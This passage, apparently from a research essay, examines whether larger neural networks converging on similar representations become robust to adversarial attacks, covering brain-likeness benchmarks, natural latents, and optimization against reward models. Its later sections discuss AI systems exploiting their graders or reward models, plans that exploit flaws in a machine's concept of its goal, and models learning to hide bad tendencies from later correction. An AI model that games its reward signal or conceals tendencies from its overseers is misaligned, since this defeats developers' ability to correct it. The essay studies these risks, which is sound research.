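| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

A model's average similarity to brains or human behaviour therefore predicts its robustness only very weakly. Task performance is a better predictor at the smallest perturbation budget, but at the largest, none of the three measures has a statistically significant relationship with robustness.

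The largest budget in the table is 1/255, whereas the usual one for ImageNet is 4/255. Hoak and colleagues chose small budgets because at larger ones so many models score near zero that there is little left to compare. Any benefit of human-likeness therefore appears against the weakest attacks and mostly disappears well before they reach the usual strength.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. At the larger budgets, the best neural predictor was how well a model matched responses to natural textures in V2, an early visual area. Among the engineering benchmarks, the best predictors used pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Models that classified these pictures by shape, as people do, tended to be more robust. At the smallest budget, robust models also tended, like people, to have trouble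 recognizing an object whose parts were in the wrong arrangement.

These correlations are stronger than those for the averages but still moderate. Hoak and colleagues plot the correlations on a scale that ends at 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation. Testing so many benchmarks also produces some correlations by chance. If none of the 105 benchmarks were related to robustness, the largest correlation across 144 independent models would still typically be a little above 0.2. Many of the models are variants of each other, which raises that figure further.

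The results are harder to interpret because some of the 144 models had adversarial training, which could increase both robustness and reliance on shape. When Hoak and colleagues mapped the models by their benchmark scores, the robust ones formed a tight cluster, while the fragile ones were scattered. They take this as evidence that a specific kind of human-likeness leads to robustness. But the cluster could equally consist of models with similar adversarial training, since such training tends to make networks alike.

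A better test of cause and effect would be to change how brain-like a model is and then attack it. Qian and colleagues cite work by Dapello and colleagues, who trained networks to match recordings from monkey inferior temporal cortex and found that the networks became more robust. This is some evidence that similarity to the brain can help, but the results of such tests depend on the strength of the attack. Hoak and colleagues had to exclude seven models with a first stage designed to imitate the primary visual cortex, because the design interfered with AutoAttack. They suspect that similar interference made earlier reports of these models' robustness too favourable.

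Misleading verbal pressure can also make models that combine vision and language abandon a correct answer. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 such models with, for example, prompts that denied an object in a picture was there. Models more similar to the early visual areas of the human brain tended to abandon correct answers less. This correlation (−0.44) was significant, but with only 12 models its plausible range runs from −0.74 to −0.03. Overall similarity to human brain activity didn't significantly predict resistance. Of the 30 combinations of brain region and type of pressure, only one was significant, and chance alone would produce one or two.

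### Images that divide robust classifiers

A model may be robust to small changes in photographs and still draw category boundaries in different places than people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for such differences by making robust classifiers disagree. They used two convolutional networks and two transformers, all adversarially trained on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255. Accuracy under attacks of that size ranged from 42% to 62%.

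To make each image, they chose two classifiers $f$ and $g$ and two categories, such as "lion" and "race car". A search then adjusted the inputs of an image generator to find a picture $x$ that minimizes

$$-\log f(\text{lion} \mid x) - \log g(\text{race car} \mid x)$$

Each term falls towards zero as the classifier becomes certain of its assigned category, so a low total means that one classifier confidently labels the picture a lion and the other a race car. When both classifiers were robust, earlier searches that adjusted pixels directly had often produced pictures people couldn't recognize. The generator had learned from real photographs, so its pictures contained object-like shapes, though many looked strange.

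Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 such images from eight categories. Sixty participants each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two categories and stating how confident they were. The researchers scored each classifier on the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The classifiers predicted a participant's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants who saw the same image matched the participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten participants agreed, the classifiers stayed close to 50%.

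Part of this result follows from the design. The two classifiers being compared always disagree, so every human choice matches exactly one of them, and the average over all four has to be 50%. A single classifier could still have scored well above 50% if the others had scored lower. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who shared one classifier's preferences, that classifier predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of their choices. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four is clearly closer to people than the rest, but it can't show how close the four are to people as a group.

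A comparison with 17 other robust models avoids this problem, because nobody used them to make or select the images. On average, these models agreed with a participant's choice 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the models got a little over halfway from chance to the level of agreement between people. The models agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. Adversarial training may have made these networks more similar on photographs, but a search could still find many images on which they disagree.

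Across 17 models with 23 to 198 million parameters and robust accuracies of 39% to 61%, neither size nor robustness correlated significantly with how well the models agreed with people. With only 17 models, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relation. The models also differed in training data and methods.

Reznik and colleagues point out that these disagreements don't contradict the models' robustness scores. Adversarial training keeps a model's answer stable within a small distance of each training photograph, but it doesn't directly constrain the model's answers elsewhere in image space, where most of the generated images lie. People may have individual blind spots there too, which are hard to find because nobody can run the same kind of search directly on a person's visual system. But the search didn't target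 the 17 models either, and they still differed from people more than people differed from each other.

### Images from robust models that sway people and monkeys

There is also good evidence that robust networks share some of people's sensitivities. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs to change how a ResNet-50 classified them, then showed them for a fifth of a second to people, who chose among nine categories such as dog, frog and bird. Changes designed with a standard network hardly affected people's answers. With changes designed on a robust network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When those changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing.

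The changes were small compared with the usual difference between two photographs, but large for an attack. Their L2 norm was 30, ten times the limit used to train the network. Spread evenly over the picture, that is about 20/255 per colour value. People needed changes about twice as large as a similar robust network did to be misled equally often. Since most people no longer saw the original category, many of the changed pictures probably no longer fitted their label. The results are better evidence that people and robust networks respond to the same visible features than that people are easy to fool.

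It is less clear whether image changes designed using standard networks affect people at all. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that subtle changes do influence people's judgments. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that apparent agreement between people and networks on adversarial images dropped to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

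Recordings from monkeys give a clearer comparison of standard and robust networks. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, fitted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to activity at sites in the IT cortex of two macaques. Both predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter photographs in 11 steps that should gradually raise or lower a site's activity. They measured how closely the actual activity followed the steps, averaged over five sites in each monkey:

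| Network used to alter the photographs | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |

The two networks scored equally on ordinary photographs but differed greatly in how they predict responses to altered ones. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), a conference abstract, reports similar success with a robust vision transformer.

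Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, offer an explanation that closely resembles the linear example with off-data directions. Suppose a neuron's true response to an image with features $x$ is $w \cdot x$, and the fitted model is

$$\hat w \cdot x = (w + u) \cdot x$$

where the error $u$ points in a direction along which photographs hardly vary. Let $w$ have length 1 and $u$ length 3, at right angles to each other. If photographs vary by about 1 along $w$ but only 0.01 along $u$, the typical prediction error is just 0.03. To raise the response, however, a search moves the image along $\hat w$, mostly in the direction of the error. For each unit moved, the model predicts a rise of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, while the neuron's response rises by only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. The model predicts responses to photographs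 almost perfectly but overestimates its control over the neuron tenfold.

Small, targeted changes can also affect neurons strongly. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that neurons in the monkey visual system were about as susceptible to adversarial changes as robust networks. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) used a model that Reznik and colleagues class as adversarially trained to make nearly invisible changes to photographs. In three monkeys, these changes shifted the activity of small groups of IT neurons in chosen directions by an average of 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unintended change. The effects were smaller and less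 precise than the model predicted. Both studies concern neural activity, so they don't show that the monkeys mistook one object for another.

These findings are consistent with the disagreements Reznik and colleagues found. If an image sways both a network and a person, they share at least one sensitivity, but they can share many and still put the boundary between two categories in different places. The robust networks in these experiments shared far more of people's sensitivities than the standard ones did, which supports a link between robustness and human-likeness. But adversarial training made those networks robust, so the results don't show that human-like representations make a network robust without such training.

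### Similarity and robustness in the same models

The easiest way to test the argument from convergence would be to take one family of models of different sizes with the same training, measure how similar their representations are to those of other models, attack them, and check whether similarity and robustness rise together. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence for or against a link remains indirect. Klabunde and colleagues came closest by comparing representations at several levels of robustness, but they varied the adversarial training budget, not network size.

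Keeping the training method fixed matters because a sample that mixes methods can show a strong link between similarity and robustness even when there is none within each method. Suppose standard models have similarity scores spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5 and 0% robust accuracy, while an equal number of adversarially trained models have scores spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8 and 50% robust accuracy. Similarity is unrelated to robustness within each group, but the correlation across all the models is about 0.93. The link that Feather and colleagues found between robustness and recognizable metamers was also largely a difference between groups.

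For vision models with standard training, comparing representational similarity with robustness would probably show no link at the usual perturbation budgets, where robust accuracy is close to zero for models of every size. A link could still exist at much smaller budgets, where robustness differs enough between models to detect one. The result for language models is harder to predict because the effect of size varies so much between tasks.

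## What does the gap imply for natural abstractions under optimization?

Larger models group ordinary inputs more similarly to one another, but without adversarial training their robustness has improved little or irregularly. This gap matters most for natural abstractions when something optimizes against them. For example, a planner might pick the plan that best fits its concept of a good outcome, or a developer might train a language model to get high scores from another model. What the natural abstraction hypothesis implies in such cases depends on what makes an abstraction natural.

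### What a natural latent guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when it is possible to translate one agent's concepts into another's. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observations $X_1, \dots, X_n$, such as patches of a picture. But they may explain these observations with different latents, which are quantities that a model infers instead of observing, such as a temperature. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions. One is mediation:

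$$P[X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda] = \prod_j P[X_j \mid \Lambda]$$

Once an agent knows $\Lambda$, the parts hold no further information about each other. The other condition is redundancy:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_j) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } j$$

The entropy $H$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after the agent has seen part $j$. If $\epsilon = 0$, each part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. The temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium meets both conditions for chunks of gas that are far apart. Every chunk has the same temperature, and given that temperature, the molecules in one chunk don't help predict those in another.

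Requiring every single part to reveal the latent is demanding, and a discussion in *natural latents the math* treats this as the strongest version of the condition. One roll of a die doesn't reveal whether the die is biased, although a large enough set of rolls does. Grouping the observations can solve this problem. Wentworth and Lorell describe flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, noting whether heads or tails came up more often, and then doing the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the flips in either batch nearly always reveal the other batch's result, and the remaining uncertainty averages only about 0.06 bits.

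Their main theorem is that any latent that meets the mediation condition determines any latent that meets the redundancy condition. With two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, this holds because everything they have in common must go through the mediating latent, and a redundant latent is something they have in common, since either part reveals it. If Alice's latent is natural, it is therefore a function of any latent Bob uses to explain how the parts are related.

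No other kind of latent gives her this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. By the same argument, it must also be a function of $X_2$, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

Small errors in mediation and redundancy cause only small errors in the translation, but the theorem can fail when Alice's and Bob's predictions differ slightly. This matters for comparing people with AI systems, because the two sets of predictions will rarely match exactly.

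Redundancy gives some protection against an attacker who can change only a few parts of the input. Suppose each of nine patches in a picture reveals the colour of a bicycle. If the attacker repaints four of them, a majority vote still gives the right colour, and the disagreement is a warning that something is wrong. But the usual adversarial attack changes every patch slightly, and neither condition for a natural latent includes a measure of distance between inputs. The rule that reads the colour from a patch could therefore give a different answer after a shift of 8/255, even though the colour is still a natural latent.

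Because the conditions are averages weighted by probability, they also constrain very little outside the distribution. If an agent finds two colours equally likely for one input in a million but is certain about all the others, its average entropy is a millionth of a bit. The conditions place no restriction on inputs with zero probability. Two agents may therefore share exactly the same natural latent on everything they expect to see, yet infer different values for it from an image that neither expects. In the linear example with off-data directions, for instance, even a proof that $w \cdot x$ is a natural abstraction would leave the off-data weights $v$ unconstrained.

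### How a search exploits the error

The linear example also shows what happens when something searches for a high score. In the score $w \cdot x + v \cdot x$, let $w \cdot x$ stand for the concept that all the models share and $v \cdot x$ for an error that is zero on real inputs. As before, $w$ has length 1 and $v$ length 10, at right angles. The step of length $r$ that raises the score most is parallel to $w + v$, and it raises the score by

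$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{101}} + \frac{100\,r}{\sqrt{101}} = r\sqrt{101}$$

The first term is the gain from the concept and the second is the gain from the error, so the concept accounts for only 1/101 of the improvement, or about 1%.

This happens even when the search has no access to the model's weights. If it tries random steps in all directions and keeps the one with the highest score, the concept's expected share of the gain is again 1/101, because random steps typically change $v \cdot x$ ten times as much as $w \cdot x$. This holds for normally distributed steps. With thicker-tailed errors, like those El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed, the share can shrink further as the search goes on. But if the search only picks the best of many real inputs, all of the gain comes from the concept.

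In this example the search mostly wastes effort, since the concept's own value still rises by about $0.1r$. The search does harm only if each unit of movement along $v$ makes the outcome worse by more than 0.1. The result is then worse than not searching, even though the score rises by $10r$.

Averaging the scores of several models can help, depending on whether they make the same errors. With 100 models whose error vectors are all at right angles to each other, the average error vector has a length of $10/\sqrt{100} = 1$. The concept's share of the gain then rises to one half. If all 100 models have the same $v$, averaging changes nothing and the share stays at 1/101. More generally, if there are $m$ models and the average cosine between two of their error vectors is $\rho$, the average error vector $\bar v$ satisfies

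$$\|\bar v\|^2 = 100\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Even a small overlap greatly limits the concept's share. With $\rho = 0.1$, the share is only about 8% for 100 models, and adding more models cannot raise it above 1/11, or about 9%.

Convergence can thus make averaging more useful if the models come to share $w$, or less useful if they come to share $v$. Real networks share some non-robust features, so they make some of the same errors. Attacks transfer much less between different designs than between near-copies, so an average over different designs should be harder to exploit than an average over copies of one design.

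Limiting the search works better in this example. Suppose real inputs have a standard deviation of about 1 along $w$ and 0.01 along $v$, and the search penalizes each step by how unusual it is, measured in these standard deviations. The best step then gets 99% of its gain from the concept, although the model is as flawed as before. But such a search can't find anything very different from the data, including solutions that people would like.

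### Rival readings of the gap

Models' representations become more similar with scale, but the models remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks. This pattern has at least five possible interpretations. Few of the researchers in the table framed their work in terms of natural abstractions, so the table lists those whose views come closest to each interpretation.

| Reading | Closest holders | Prediction |
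|---|---|---|
| Networks have not reached the natural abstraction | Goodfellow and colleagues | Networks become harder to fool as their concepts get closer to people's, even with standard training |
| Networks hold it but detect it by fragile cues | Ilyas and colleagues; Gorton and Lewis | Removing the cues, or the interference between features, makes a network robust |
| It holds only on ordinary inputs | Yudkowsky | Realistic amounts of extra computing power leave errors that a strong search can find |
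| The attack standard is partly ill-posed | Bartoldson and colleagues | Much of the gap disappears without the attacked images that no longer fit their label |
| Scale works, but slowly | Christiano | Robust accuracy keeps rising with size and data under adversarial training |

A network can make no errors on a large test set and still miss the concept it was meant to learn. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which a network was trained to classify points by which of two spheres they lay on. The spheres had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid instead of a sphere, and most of the ellipsoid's axes had the wrong length.

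The geometry explains how both can be true. Write the boundary as

$$\sum_i a_i x_i^2 = 1$$

To classify every point correctly, each $a_i$ must lie between about 0.59 (which is $1/1.3^2$) and 1. A random point's length is spread over all the axes, so classifying it correctly only requires the average of the $a_i$ to lie in that range. If one $a_i$ is 1.2, a point on the inner sphere that lies on that axis gets a value of 1.2 and the wrong label. Random sampling in many dimensions almost never produces such a point, but a search finds it easily.

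This result fits the view that networks haven't reached the abstraction, because the correct rule depends only on distance from the centre. It fits poorly with the view that the abstraction holds on all ordinary inputs, because the errors, though extremely rare, lie on the spheres the data comes from. But the first view's main prediction has held up poorly in real vision models, where average similarity to brains or human behaviour hardly predicts robustness.

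The case for fragile cues is that networks often seem to have learned more than their mistakes suggest. Zack M. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* repeats Katja Grace's observation that image generators easily make realistic human faces, whereas a programmer writing rules for faces by hand might leave out the nostrils. A commenter replied that generating faces only means producing more samples like the training data, where nobody would expect adversarial problems. If someone instead asks for samples with a very unlikely property, generation becomes a kind of optimization, and the same weaknesses could appear. Realistic faces are therefore evidence that a model has the concept of a face, but not that the concept remains reliable under optimization.

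Removing the fragile cues has also proved harder than this reading suggests. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on images built to contain only robust features were still vulnerable to strong attacks. Those images may still have contained some fragile cues, so the result doesn't refute the reading.

Another argument is that adversarial errors are ordinary errors that someone went looking for. Suppose one classifier is right 99% of the time and another, with independent errors, is right 99.9% of the time. Among the inputs that exactly one of them gets wrong, the weaker classifier is wrong in about 10 cases out of 11. Anyone with the better classifier can therefore find the weaker one's errors by looking for disagreements, so complete robustness would require complete accuracy. But this stretches the usual meaning of an adversarial example. A photograph of the sun that a network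 labels "cat" is just an error, whereas adversarial examples are surprising because they are so close to images that the network gets right.

Some categories may not have a boundary that a classifier could learn robustly. In the comments on Davis's essay, one reader suggested that the line between profitable and unprofitable business plans is fractal, so a small change to most plans makes no difference, but a small change to a carefully chosen plan changes whether it is profitable. Another reader replied that there is still a fact about which plans make money, so if a model is accurate on normal plans and wrong on artificial ones, that looks like a limitation of the model. For pictures of animals, the reply seems right in most cases. After Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid attacked images, a gap of 17 percentage points remained between their network and people.

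Davis leans cautiously towards the view that better methods, perhaps with more compute, will remove most of the errors. He gives particular weight to the experiments in which images designed to fool robust networks also swayed people. He also points out that fooling Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier mostly required meaningful changes, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 7 or a 4.

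One commenter doubted that this success would carry over from images to an AI's goals. Adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and a correct label for each attacked input. For images, researchers assume that everything within a small distance of a horse is still a horse. No similar rule holds for plans, since a small change can turn a good plan into a disastrous one, and an AI that plans in the real world isn't limited to small changes. Asking people to judge every plan would be slow, and people can be fooled too. We can therefore infer little from slow progress on CIFAR-10 about how soon anyone could make a concept such as "good for people" robust.

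### Do models that scale also generalize alike?

Two commenters in the same thread discussed the step from convergence to robustness. The first argued that networks rely too much on fine, high-frequency patterns and too little on shape, which suggests that they generalize differently from people. The second replied that this had turned out to be false at scale. A vision transformer with roughly 20 billion parameters classified objects by shape much more than earlier networks did. The second commenter said that adversarial examples still exist for such a model but look less strange to people. On this view, different architectures make different mistakes but become more similar as they grow, as one would expect of any system that approximates Bayesian reasoning.

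The first commenter accepted that both systems would make fewer mistakes on familiar data, but asked whether they would also generalize more alike outside it. The second commenter conceded most of what the argument from convergence needs, answering that neither system would generalize very well and that any success would come from features already present in familiar data. People aren't born with vision that handles every new situation either. They manage by experimenting, reflecting and telling each other what they have learned.

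The second commenter also guessed that most learners become uncertain on unfamiliar inputs and fall back on roughly uniform predictions, but added that nobody had studied this very thoroughly. If the guess is right, larger models might agree on strange inputs only because none of them has learned anything useful about those inputs, as happened with some of the molecule models that Edamadaka and colleagues compared. The guess would also apply only to inputs that nobody selected. The noise-like images that Salvatore and colleagues found got confident labels because the search selected for confidence.

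The first commenter wondered why a network should need such a huge dataset to acquire a human-like preference for shape. The second estimated that someone who sees 60 frames a second for 12 hours a day takes in almost 9.5 billion frames in ten years, compared with about 10 million images in ImageNet. This makes the amount of data seem less excessive, but it only partly settles the disagreement, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and so hold much less information than the same number of separate photographs.

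### Must an agent search against its own concepts?

Errors in a concept matter less if no system is searching for them. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that an AI system with decent but imperfect concepts has no reason to search for such errors. He criticizes a common design in which one part of a system proposes plans, another part grades them, and the system's only goal is a high grade. Such a system benefits from any plan that deceives the grader. Turner doubts that anyone can build a grader that withstands this, even for a goal as simple as planting flowers, because the difficulty comes from the search for highly graded plans.

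He illustrates the alternative with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares only about how his mother would rate his plans. As he gets smarter, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and would rate plans involving the gym slightly higher, and he ends up with plans that have little to do with schoolwork. The other child cares about working hard. His idea of hard work may be imprecise, but he uses it to choose what to do and doesn't search for whatever would score highest by it. If he foresees that a line of thought would trick him into being lazy, he avoids it because he would get less work done.

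The same would apply to a machine whose goal is to get more diamonds. It would choose what to think about next partly based on whether doing so would lead to more diamonds, and looking for flaws in its own concept of a diamond would not. Turner expects it to search mainly among plans like those that have worked before, which in the linear example means that $v \cdot x$ stays small. He accepts that it could still choose a bad plan by accident, and that an outside party could feed it misleading inputs, as happened to the superhuman Go programs.

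A critic replied that this doesn't solve the problem, because the machine's concept of a diamond might still differ slightly from its programmer's. The machine would then see a plan that exploits the difference as a clever new way of making diamonds, while the programmer would see a loophole. The machine's goal of not fooling itself doesn't help, because by its own standards it isn't being fooled.

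A longer debate about the same argument used "liemonds", objects that the machine's concept wrongly counts as diamonds. The critic pointed out that planning programs often simulate many possible futures and choose the one that a value function rates highest. The critic argued that such a program would find liemonds in a new environment where they are easy to make, even if training had removed every error it could exploit before. The defender answered that training would have strengthened habits that led to real diamonds, such as studying geology, but not an interest in loopholes, so the machine wouldn't necessarily seek out errors in its concept.

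The two sides were partly discussing different kinds of planner. The defender agreed that a planner that effectively rates every possible future needs a robust value function, but thought such planners were too inefficient to be competitive. The critic thought efficient versions were possible, and saw no reason why a limited planner's shortcuts would skip the bad plans. So the main disagreement is about what kind of planning capable AI systems will do. Measurements of robustness can't settle that, but they show how much would go wrong if the critic is right.

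### Optimizing against reward models

Turner's argument concerns what a finished agent tries to do, but during training the developer's algorithm does the searching, regardless of the agent's goals. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper supplies the system's training signal. The risk is smaller if the helper only inspects the system and has little effect on what training rewards.

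Reward models are the standard example of such a helper. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized against reward models of different sizes. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It provided the preference labels for training smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimized answers against a small reward model and scored them with the large one.

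They measured the amount of optimization by how far the distribution of answers had moved from where it started. If $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, this distance is $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$. The simplest way to optimize is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one that the small reward model likes best. The large model's score then followed

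$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which answers initially improve, and $\beta$ describes how quickly errors in the small reward model offset that improvement. With reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights, the formula was $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Both curves rise, peak and then fall, even though the small reward model's score keeps rising.

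Larger reward models gave higher peaks, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. In a made-up example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. If a larger reward model has the same $\alpha$ but a $\beta$ of 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, or the best of about 1,400 answers. Scale therefore lets a developer optimize for longer before the answers get worse, but it doesn't remove the peak.

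The experiment may make reward models look safer than they are, because the stand-in for human judgment was also a language model. If the large and small models share an error, like the shared $v$ in the linear example, answers that exploit it get high scores from both and count as real improvements.

Size helped less against the direct attacks of 2025 and 2026. The largest of Tamber and colleagues' three reward models was about as easy to fool as the smallest, and Howe and colleagues' classifiers became more robust with size only on some tasks.

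These results are compatible with the smooth improvement in 2022 if size mainly corrects errors on fairly ordinary text. Choosing the best of $n$ answers only selects from text the language model might have written anyway, and a search with a penalty for unusual steps is similarly constrained. Tamber and colleagues edited the text directly, which can produce wording that a language model would hardly ever choose. That would fit the view that concepts hold up mainly on ordinary inputs, but three reward models are thin evidence, and the studies also differed in training data and measures of success.

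Developers can also keep correcting the reward model during training. One optimistic view is that the reward model only has to be right about the answers the current language model gives, not about every possible answer. When an error shows up in training, people mark down the strange answers and the developer updates the reward model. Poor robustness would then mostly mean that training needs more human feedback, and larger models have so far tended to learn more from each piece of feedback.

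A sceptic answered that the extra feedback could be enormous if people have to correct most errors one at a time. Adversarial training corrects errors in much the same way, and it has left networks vulnerable. The sceptic was most worried about training models to do things that no person can do, because this takes many more steps than bringing out an ability the model already has, and human feedback may not keep up. The two also disagreed about the consequences of an exploited reward model. The optimist expected mainly useless answers, which a developer would notice and have a commercial reason to fix. The sceptic feared that rewarding bad behaviour even for a while could strengthen tendencies, and that later corrections would teach the model to hide them instead of removing them.
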